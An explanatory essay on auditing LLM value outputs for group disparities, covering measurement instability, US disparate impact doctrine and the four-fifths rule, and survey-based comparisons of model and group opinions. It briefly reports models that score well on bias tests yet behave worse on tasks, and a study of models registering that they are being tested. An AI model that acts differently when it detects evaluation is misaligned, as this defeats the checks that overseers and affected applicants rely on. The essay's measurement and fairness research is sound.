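# Auditing the Values in AI Model Outputs for Unequal Effects on Groups When the Measurements Are Unstable

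## What is audited, and why the measurement moves

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, many questions that involve values, such as whether to report a colleague, which applicant to interview, or whether a government did well. An audit for unequal effects examines whether the values in the answers leave members of some demographic groups worse off than others. Such audits are difficult because the values they measure can change when only the layout of the question changes.

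In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models of the time survey questions like "How important is religion in your life?", with the answer options in two orders. Option 1 is "Very important" in one order and "Not at all important" in the other. A model that replies "1" both times has given opposite answers, and the auditor may have learned more about its tendency to choose 1 than about its views on religion. All five models changed some of their answers when only the order changed.

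Suppose an employer wants to use such a model to sort job applicants, and an auditor has to sign a statement on whether the model's values disadvantage religious applicants. The auditor must decide which of the two answers to believe, and whether either one, even if it were stable, would have any bearing on what happens to an applicant.

A value-laden output is a model answer that expresses or depends on a judgement of what is good, fair or important. The reply about religion is one, and so is a score for a cover letter, even though it contains no general opinion. A model's value orientation is the pattern of values that its outputs show across many questions or cases. The prompt is the text that a user or a program sends to the model. The prompt format is every feature of the prompt that should not change its meaning, including wording, tone, the order and labels of the options, and whether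 it asks for ratings or rankings. A group effect is a difference between demographic groups in what their members get from a model's outputs, or in what those outputs contain about them.

### From values to a group effect

A value orientation harms nobody until something connects it to people. Three routes can do so: distance, treatment and decisions.

Distance means that the values in a model's answers are closer to some groups' values than to others'. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten questions from an international values survey. They used the answers to place the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which positions countries by their residents' answers about religion, authority, abortion and similar matters. Two models could not be placed because they refused questions the map requires. The other ten, several of them from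 Chinese developers, all landed in the half of the map where populations put self-expression above economic and physical security. A user from a country in the other half may get advice based on other people's priorities. This is not necessarily harmful, and there is no agreed target to measure it against. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) notes that it is unclear which group, if any, a model should agree with.

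Treatment means that a model answers people differently according to who they seem to be. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes one form, implicit personalisation, in which a model infers a user's background from subtle cues in the prompt and adjusts its answer. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, looked for such differences in answers to requests for medical, salary and legal advice where the right answer does not depend on race or gender. In one request, a New Hampshire worker who gets no overtime pay asks whether the employer is breaking the law. The researchers signalled the user's race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversation or a plain label. The gap between Black and White users varied in size with the signal and sometimes changed direction, so how a model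 treats Black users has to be measured separately for each signal.

When a model makes decisions, its values influence its judgements about people, even when the prompt doesn't mention anyone's group. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of cover letters for technology jobs in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and recorded which version each model preferred. If a model favours the individualist version, and applicants from some communities write more often about the team than about themselves, the model will pick fewer of those applicants even without seeing their names. Lawyers use the term "disparate impact" for unequal harm from a rule that is neutral on its face. In the United States, the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for when such a shortfall counts as evidence of disparate impact.

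In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch fixed and varied only the founder's name and university. In all sixteen runs of the basic pitch, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua got more money than founders from Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Facchini does not call this unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and an elite degree might have economic value. The premium would still affect groups unequally wherever one group holds fewer elite degrees than another. Group membership can also affect a decision directly. Across 29 models, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found hiring decisions that favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones.

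Testing only the cheapest route, which is nearly always the questionnaire, does not show what happens on the others. A model that gives every user the same answer, word for word, can still express values that are much closer to one group's than to another's. A model whose survey answers all match the national average may still give lower scores to collectivist cover letters, because no survey question tested how it scores a letter.

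In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard psychological tests of sexism and racism. They also counted gender-stereotyped words in reference letters that the models wrote for men and women, and compared the neighbourhoods that the models recommended to Black and White users moving to American cities. Models that behaved worse in these tasks tended to have better test scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. One explanation the researchers offer is that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. They used only one task for each trait, so the reversal may not generalise, but it does show that a good test score is not enough to assume a model's letters will be unbiased.

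Different measures sometimes agree. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines an urban variety of Dutch that draws on Sranan, Moroccan heritage languages and English. Participants associated it with people with a migration background in both a word-association task and a direct rating task. But both tasks measure associations, not decisions about people. An auditor who wants to infer decisions from attitudes has to show that the two are linked in the system being audited.

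### Why the numbers move

Some of the movement is chance. A model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions of American presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for thirty days. The second run each day immediately followed the first and used the same prompt, yet the two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the chatbot.

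The wording and tone of a prompt also affect the measurement. When Nguyen and Ahmad kept their questions fixed and changed only the tone of the accompanying instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, a model could move on the map by about the distance between two countries. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) gives a reason to expect such shifts. In a survey of people, the questionnaire is separate from the respondent, but a language model's prompt both poses the question and helps define the persona that answers it, so changing the prompt also changes the respondent.

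The order of the answer options also matters. When Jung and colleagues reversed the scale between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", two of the models kept fewer than a third of their answers on at least one test. The order of items in a list seems to matter too, but less. Vasilyev shuffled the presidential actions each day, and scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points beyond the same-day noise, most likely because of the shuffling.

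Rating and ranking can also give different results. In the cover-letter experiment, Khan and colleagues had the models rate each letter alone and compare the two letters side by side. The measured preference differed between the two methods on three of six cultural dimensions. Individualism against collectivism was not one of the three, but it did shift with the length of the rating scale. The most striking change came from removing a neutral option when GPT-4o had to choose between saving a life in one country and a life in another. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without a middle, it produced a ranking of nationalities. An auditor who used only the four-point scale would have reported a bias that does not appear on the five-point scale.

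The auditor can vary all of these on purpose, but the model's provider controls silent updates. In his thirty days, Vasilyev caught three changes in the services behind the chatbots. At Mistral, the main visible sign was a renamed menu option, but from that day the scores became milder and the stated confidence fell by about one point out of five. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgements on five days in September 2026, but neither the interface nor the model's replies about itself showed any change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts a starker example, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

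Some results are fairly stable across chatbots and prompts. Two different chatbots gave the same presidential action opposite signs on the same day in only about 4% of Vasilyev's comparisons, and all five configurations ranked the four administrations in the same order. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that changes to the prompt mostly altered the intensity of a value and seldom its direction. These measurements can therefore show roughly where a model leans. They are less reliable for auditing group effects, which depends on the size of the gap between groups. A shift that leaves the general lean unchanged can still erase or reverse a small gap.

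*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined scores for how far models register that they are being tested, and found that the models' ranking changed with the prompt. Averaging over more prompts can repair such a comparison, but averaging over more test items cannot.

### Reliability, validity and some statistics

Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how far a measurement captures what its users take it to capture. A test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, could count polite phrases and return the same score every time. It would be highly reliable but not valid, because it would measure politeness, and a model that flattered users without polite phrases would pass. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns against confusing politeness with sycophancy. An unreliable test can't be valid either, because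 if the score changes widely with every rewording, no single score can be trusted as a measure of anything. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but not sufficient, a rule Nguyen and Ahmad take from psychology.

Language models can describe themselves consistently without describing their behavior accurately. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 models respond to 300 items about their own habits, thirty times each. The self-descriptions were very consistent. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between self-description and rating was 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Long-windedness was a partial exception, at 0.40.

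The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. In the opinion data that Khan and colleagues used, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, so a typical country was about a tenth of the scale from the average. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how precise it is. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. The interval for Contreras's 0.09 runs from −0.07 to 0.18, which is compatible with no relation or a weak one, but hardly with a strong one. A difference is statistically significant, by convention, when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time if no real difference existed. This is written p < 0.05. A difference that doesn't meet this threshold may still be real, since the study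 may have been too small to detect it.

A re-audit by Facchini shows how much such details matter. It compares 5,400 calls to an OpenAI model on 14 September 2025 with 5,400 made exactly a year later, using byte-identical investment prompts and the same dated model name. The premium for an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. This fall is significant if every call counts as separate evidence. But the calls contained only 36 founder names, and the fall is not significant on a stricter test that treats the name as the unit of evidence. On that test, none of the audit's other eight effects changed significantly either, after correcting for the nine tests. Taken together, however, the nine effects did change (p = 0.005). The overall pattern of bias was therefore different a year later, but the data cannot establish which effects changed, or whether OpenAI had altered the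 way it served the model or put another model behind the name.

### What a certificate covers

Certifying a system here means signing a statement that names the system, its version and its intended use, and specifies the range of prompts covered. Omitting any of these details causes problems.

The most obvious reason measurements move is that the model version changes. Facchini describes an audit result as a dated claim about an object that the provider controls. Of the four models from September 2025, two had shut down within fourteen months, one was no longer available through the service used for the audit, and OpenAI had announced an end date for the fourth. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice of such changes, while an audit in New York City can serve as evidence for a year. A replacement model may also show the same bias in a different measure. DeepSeek's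 earlier model mostly gave elite founders larger sums, while its successor mostly funded them more often, so an auditor who checked only the sums would have missed most of the successor's premium for elite founders. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model in the compliance documents may not be the one that customers are using.

An audit needs to name the use it covers because, as the reference letters showed, a result from one task may be useless for another. Even within start-up investment, five of the six models that Facchini tested on several pitches showed an elite premium between 1.6 and 2.7 times as large for one pitch as for another. The audit also needs to name the range of prompts, because an auditor who tried only one order of options has evidence only about that order.

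A defensible certificate for the employer described at the start might state that, in October 2026, this version of the model produced no score gap between religious and other applicants larger than a margin set beforehand. It would specify that the model was scoring English cover letters for software jobs under the forty prompt formats in the annex. The certificate no longer applies if the employer moves to a new version in November or starts using the model to rank interview transcripts.

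## The legal tests for disparate impact and their arithmetic

A certificate of this kind depends on its margin, the largest gap that counts as too small to matter. For hiring in the United States, the obvious source for a margin is disparate impact law, where courts and regulators have used two numerical tests since the 1970s. Both tests are useful for auditing a language model, but nobody designed them for a system that an auditor can query as often as the budget allows, and passing them does not settle a legal case.

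### The three-step burden

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which took effect on 2 July 1965, forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Until that year Duke Power, an electricity company, had confined Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, to the Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. When the company dropped this policy, it required a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests to start in any other department.

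Duke Power's diploma and test requirements did not mention race. But 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school by 1960, compared with 12% of Black men, and in another case 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer can defend such a practice only by showing "business necessity", meaning that the practice is related to job performance. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements were, and white employees without diplomas were doing their jobs well and being promoted.

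The Court concluded that any test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". A model that gives higher scores to cover letters with an individualist tone measures the person in the abstract, unless someone shows that people who write such letters do the job better. The premium for elite universities that Facchini found in start-up funding closely resembles Duke Power's diploma rule. If an employer's model applied the same premium and this lowered a protected group's chances, the employer would have to show that a university's name predicts good work.

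The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made disparate impact claims harder to win. At salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska, Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning line, while white workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more. A lower court had treated this difference as enough to establish an initial case, but five of the nine justices disagreed. They held that the proper comparison is between the people in the better jobs and the qualified people in the labour market, or the qualified applicants where market figures are hard to get. The workers also needed separate evidence that each hiring practice they challenged had caused a disparity. These practices included nepotism, separate hiring channels and a preference for rehiring.

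In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Court applied the doctrine to subjective judgements but accepted that plaintiffs may then have difficulty identifying the specific practice responsible for a disparity. A model that scores cover letters raises the same difficulty. The practice includes the employer's prompt, rating scale and cut-off score as well as the model, so a gap that appears under a different prompt is weak evidence of a gap under the employer's. A plaintiff may also be unable to tell how much of a single score reflects tone, education or experience. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 could help, because it allows a court to treat the whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

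Congress passed that Act partly to undo *Wards Cove*. Its stated purposes, which Open Casebook reprints, include writing into law the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" from *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before 1989. A Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the resulting burden before arguing that regulators have applied it unconstitutionally:

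1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Under *Wards Cove*, the employer only had to produce some evidence at step 2, and the plaintiff then had to disprove it. Since 1991, the employer has had to persuade the court. Most audits of language models provide only a measured gap between groups, which is evidence for step 1 alone.

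### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Section 4D contains the four-fifths rule, which appears in the EEOC's regulations (EEOC, 2024). A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a higher ratio as such evidence. If an employer selects 60% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio is 50/60, or 0.83, and the employer passes the four-fifths rule.

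The word "generally" allows exceptions in both directions. A gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged members of a group from applying. A gap that fails the rule may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period, or from elsewhere if the procedure was used "in the same manner in similar circumstances". A vendor's figures from another customer who used the same model with a different prompt would be hard to fit under that wording.

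The rule also covers fewer groups than Title VII. It applies to "any race, sex, or ethnic group" and omits religion, which Title VII protects. An auditor who computes an impact ratio for religious applicants is therefore applying the rule by analogy. The guidelines also exclude employers' duties concerning age and disability.

### Two or three standard deviations

The other test comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case about grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas, where 79.1% of residents were Mexican-American. Over eleven years, officials summoned 870 people as grand jurors, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. The Court asked how likely a random draw was to produce that number. A random draw would have produced about 688 on average (870 × 0.791), with a standard deviation of about 12 (√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209)). The shortfall of 349 people was about 29 standard deviations.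 The Court observed that, for large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the convention of p < 0.05, and three to about p < 0.003.

Three months later, the same method gave opposite results in one case, depending on the comparison pool. Hazelwood, a school district outside St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, and 15 of them were Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the city and surrounding county combined, which implies about 62 Black hires and a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. They made up 5.7% in the county alone, which implies about 23 Black hires and a shortfall of less than two standard deviations. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide which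 pool was right. It added that statistical proof does not always require calculating significance precisely. An auditor makes a similar choice when deciding which cover letters to feed a model, because letters written for the test may differ from those the employer receives.

*Castaneda* and *Hazelwood* both concerned intentional discrimination, but courts use significance tests in disparate impact cases too. To compare two groups directly, an auditor divides the gap in selection rates by the standard deviation that the gap would have if the groups' true rates were equal:

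z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates of the two groups, p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. With rates of 60% and 50% and 50 people in each group, p is 0.55, the standard deviation is 0.0995, and z is about 1. With 2,000 people in each group, the standard deviation falls to 0.0157 and z rises to about 6.4. The table adds two cases.

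| Selection rates | People per group | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 35% | 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 60% and 50% | 50 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 60% and 50% | 2,000 | 0.83 | 6.4 |
| 50% and 49% | 20,000 | 0.98 | 2.0 |

For given selection rates, z grows with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample doubles z. The gap between 60% and 50% reaches two standard deviations at about 200 people per group. An employer's sample is limited to the people who apply, but an auditor of a model chooses how many prompts to send. Almost any real gap becomes significant with enough prompts, even the single percentage point in the last row, but an audit that uses too few will probably miss a serious gap. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore means little unless the auditor also states the sample size and the smallest gap the audit could reliably have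 found.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but two thousand scores for the same fifty letters are evidence about only fifty letters, as with the founder names in Facchini's re-audit.

The impact ratio has the opposite weakness. It is erratic in small samples, where a few decisions can move it across the 0.80 threshold. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations in which the rule often signalled adverse impact although the groups did not differ. If an employer's true selection rate is 55% for both groups, and each has 50 applicants, chance alone puts the ratio below 0.80 in roughly one comparison out of five. With 2,000 applicants in each group, this almost never happens.

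Using both tests together catches some of these errors, but someone still has to judge practical significance, or whether a gap is large enough to matter to people. The guidelines give no formula for this. One way is to multiply the gap by the number of people from the disadvantaged group who actually apply to the employer. If 300 apply each year, a ten-point gap means about 30 fewer of them receive the favourable outcome, and a one-point gap means about three fewer. These numbers do not depend on how many prompts the auditor sent.

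### A balanced total does not excuse a biased step

Connecticut's Department of Income Maintenance required employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors to pass a written exam. About 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, against about 80% of the 259 white candidates, an impact ratio of 0.68 and a gap of nearly four standard deviations. Four Black employees who had failed sued. Before the trial, the state made promotions from among those who had passed, taking steps to include a significant number of minority candidates. It promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones.

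The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black candidates did not remedy the harm to the four whom the exam had excluded. Justice Powell objected in dissent that the plaintiffs used group figures to prove their case but would not let the employer use group figures to answer it. The Uniform Guidelines are closer to his position. Under section 4C, agencies will usually leave the components of a selection process alone if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. But the majority treated this as a policy on which cases agencies pursue, and it does not stop individuals from suing.

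A recruiter who uses a model to reject half the cover letters and then interviews the remaining applicants has a process much like Connecticut's. Careful interviewing may balance the final hires, but an audit of the hires alone would miss the applicants the model rejected. The same reasoning may apply to prompts. Suppose two recruiters at one company use different prompts, and the first recruiter's prompt disadvantages women by the same amount that the second's disadvantages men. The company's average gap is zero, but women whose letters go to the first recruiter are still disadvantaged.

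### The ratio as a stand-in for the law

Developers of fairness software have turned the four-fifths rule into a metric, often called "disparate impact". Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that this equates one enforcement shortcut with a whole body of law. A ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Regulators with limited resources use the rule outside court, and only for employment, while courts give more weight to significance tests. The ratio also does not account for business necessity or alternatives, which can decide the case.

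Translating the rule into software also changed it. The guidelines compare every group with the group that has the highest rate, but the common software metric compares a minority with the majority. In Connecticut's final promotions, white candidates were promoted at 59% of the Black rate, which is below the guidelines' four-fifths threshold. The software metric divides the Black rate by the white rate and gets 1.70, which passes. The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If an employer accepts 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.84, which passes, but the second group's rejection rate is four times the first's.

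Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. In *Teal*, the state did not even contest that its exam had a disparate impact under the 80% rule, and the parties argued about other issues. People can use the metric to open a case or shape a settlement, but it is a mistake to treat it as a verdict, and a more dangerous one with generative systems. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) presents four case studies in which popular tests could lead a company to deploy a discriminatory system.

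### Justifying a model, and finding a better one

At the second step of the burden, an employer has to justify the model's scores. The Uniform Guidelines accept several kinds of evidence. The most direct is a study showing that scores correlate with important elements of job performance. The Guidelines also call for scoring "under standardized conditions" and state that evidence sufficient for a pass/fail cut-off may not be sufficient for ranking. Both points apply especially to language models. Khan and colleagues found that a model's preferences can change depending on whether it rates letters one at a time or compares them in pairs, so a validity study of ratings may not support a ranking.

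Unstable scores make it harder for a plaintiff to prove a consistent gap. But an employer who cites the instability to dispute the gap also weakens its own claim that the tool is job related, because an unreliable score cannot be valid.

At the third step, the plaintiff looks for a less discriminatory alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) applies this step to predictive models. It starts from model multiplicity, the fact that developers can often build many models that have the same overall accuracy but select different people. One model may have a large gap between groups and another almost none, so narrowing the gap does not always lower accuracy.

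Laufer and colleagues show that a court cannot simply measure a company's model and a proposed alternative and compare the results. When a company builds a model, it has old data with known outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid. After deployment, it also has a record of new applicants, whose outcomes are mostly unknown. A rule could select everyone in the old data who turned out well, and everyone in the new data. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but it would be useless because it only memorises the old outcomes. No clear line separates this rule from an ordinary model that has fitted its data too closely. A court therefore has to estimate how an alternative would perform on future applicants, and Laufer and colleagues conclude that this requires a standard of reasonableness as well as numbers. They also prove that finding a model with a smaller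 gap and no loss of performance is computationally intractable in the worst case. In practice the search is easier. When they randomly generated alternative models on real datasets, some had smaller gaps on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance.

With a language model, an alternative may be as simple as a new prompt. If asking for ratings on a longer scale halves the gap and predicts job performance equally well, a plaintiff has a strong argument at step 3. But if someone tries two hundred prompts and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap is probably small partly by chance. Black and colleagues call the manipulative version of this practice "D-hacking", and Laufer and colleagues repeat their warning about it. The remedy is to retest the chosen prompt on letters that weren't used to choose it.

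### Where the doctrine stops

Disparate impact law fits a model best when the model helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. American law allows disparate impact claims in all three areas. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied the analysis to AI selection tools. Nine federal departments and agencies then declared in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law covers automated systems as it does other practices. The Justice Department had already told a court that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithmic tenant screening. These documents date from the previous administration, but the fit does not depend on them. In each area, someone decides whether an applicant gets a favourable outcome, so an auditor can compute a selection rate.

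Disparate impact tests fit advice poorly. When the New Hampshire worker asks a chatbot whether an employer must pay overtime, an auditor could invent a selection rate, such as the share of users whom the model advises to claim the money. But the chatbot's provider does not employ the worker, and the worker has not applied to it for anything. Disparate impact also concerns neutral practices, and advice that changes with signs of the user's race is not neutral. It looks more like disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of their group. Title VII requires proof of intent for disparate treatment, and intent is hard to find in a provider who never knew about the difference.

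The arithmetic does not apply to opinions, because it compares the rates at which groups are selected or rejected. The models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the map of world values were closer to some populations than to others, but they did not select or reject anyone. An auditor could divide one group's distance from the model by another's, but a result of 0.80 would have no legal meaning.

*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that discrimination law is fundamentally mismatched to generative AI. The law looks for a specific decision that a specific actor made by identifiable criteria, and it compares the practice with a neutral baseline. The paper argues that generative AI involves no such decision, and that its statistical default is already the outlook of the majority culture. This argument is persuasive for opinions and general advice, but less so for hiring, where an identifiable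 employer sets the prompt and the cut-off.

The European Union's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares fairness metrics with the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice and finds that computer scientists and lawyers both often leave their normative assumptions unstated. An auditor who reports a ratio in Europe still has to argue that it measures a disadvantage the law recognises.

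Some outputs fall into different categories depending on how they are used. The gendered reference letters that Jung and colleagues collected do not by themselves determine who is hired. If a former manager generates such a letter and sends it to a new employer, a plaintiff would struggle to identify a practice of the new employer that caused the harm, because that employer never ran the model. If the employer's own software writes similar summaries of each applicant for the hiring panel, the summaries are a component of its selection process, and a rejected applicant has grounds to challenge them under *Teal*.

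## Survey comparisons of model values with group values

Opinions have no selection rate, so researchers who study a model's opinions measure how close they are to those of different groups. They give the model a questionnaire that thousands of people have already answered and compare its answers with each group's. The method requires few resources, and a single run can compare dozens of groups, but it doesn't measure whether the differences disadvantage any group.

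### How the method developed

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option and compared these probabilities with the distribution of answers in 60 groups of Americans. The answers of models trained only on internet text were closest to those of people with low incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

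The shift towards the wealthy is small. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's original davinci model scored 0.80 for people with incomes under $30,000 and 0.78 for people with incomes of $100,000 or more. The later text-davinci-003, which had the feedback training, scored 0.69 and 0.71. The match worsened for both groups, but more for the poorer one. One reason for the lower scores is that text-davinci-003 put almost all its probability on a single option, such as more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, while people within real groups disagree.

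Two other early studies compared models' survey answers with those of people in different countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, found that an Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers most similar to those of Russians. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, averaging over ten descriptions of the imagined respondent. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar Western lean in models that anyone can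 download.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) offer an explanation that weakens the group findings. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey and averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. Base models, which had no further training, split their answers almost evenly, whatever the question. Models with further training varied more, but even GPT-4 was closer to an even split than to the American population on 19 of the 25 questions. An even split is always closest to the group whose own answers are most evenly divided. In the polls that Santurkar and colleagues used, those groups were the low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic respondents. The models' apparent affinity with these groups may therefore reflect how divided the groups are rather than anything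 about the models.

These models are now several generations old, and the experiment measured the probabilities of answer letters, which chatbot users never see. An auditor can still use the objection as a check by computing the score that a model with no views would get with each group.

### Ten commercial models and 50,116 respondents

The most detailed recent comparison includes a check of this kind. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose 47 questions on values and opinions and put each one 20 times to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. (Two of the ten are the same Mistral model at different reasoning settings.) For each question they took the model's most frequent answer and compared it with each respondent's:

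alignment score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

In one survey question, the model and respondents rate their agreement that obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, from 1 ("agree strongly") to 5 ("disagree strongly"). If the model answers 4 and a respondent answers 2, their answers differ by 2, so the respondent's score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A respondent who answers 5 gets 0.8. Each person's score is the average over questions, and each group's score is the average over its respondents.

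The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is four steps, so total disagreement still scores 0.2 under this formula. Santurkar and colleagues instead divide by the number of options minus one, so total disagreement scores 0 and the two studies' scores are not comparable. The formula also favors neutral answers. A model that always answers 3 on this scale is never more than two steps from any respondent, so it cannot score below 0.6.

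Across the ten models, scores rose with education and jumped noticeably between master's and doctoral degrees. They were higher for people with higher incomes and for white-collar workers, and lower for the unemployed and for more religious people. The table gives the sizes of four gaps and converts them into steps, assuming every question had five options.

| Higher-scoring and lower-scoring group | Gap in score | Average gap in steps |
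|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.45 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| Most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.0385 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 0.05 |

With so many respondents, even the smallest of these gaps is easy to distinguish from chance. But the survey has no outcome data to show whether a fifth of a step per question is large enough to matter. An average can also hide large disagreements on a few questions. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions on gender equality and on gay and lesbian rights contribute to the gaps by religion and gender, because most models either refuse such questions or answer in favour of equal rights.

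Privilege alone does not explain some of the patterns. People living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than residents of any other type of area. People who spent the least or the most time online scored higher than those in between. Whether young or old people scored higher depended on the model.

The researchers also measured how much of the variation between individual scores they could predict from country and 15 personal characteristics. Country alone accounted for between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6), about as much as the personal characteristics together, or more. Country and characteristics combined accounted for between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7). More than half the variation is therefore between people these categories do not distinguish, so a low group average is a poor guide to how far a model is from any one member of the group.

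Differences in who lives in each country do not explain the country gaps, which barely shrank when the researchers reweighted respondents to give every country roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits. The choice of questions had a much larger effect. On the 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of tradition or success, country explained far less of the variation for six of the ten models. An auditor can therefore make nationality look more or less important by choosing broad political questions or narrow personal ones.

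### What repeats, refusals and one template conceal

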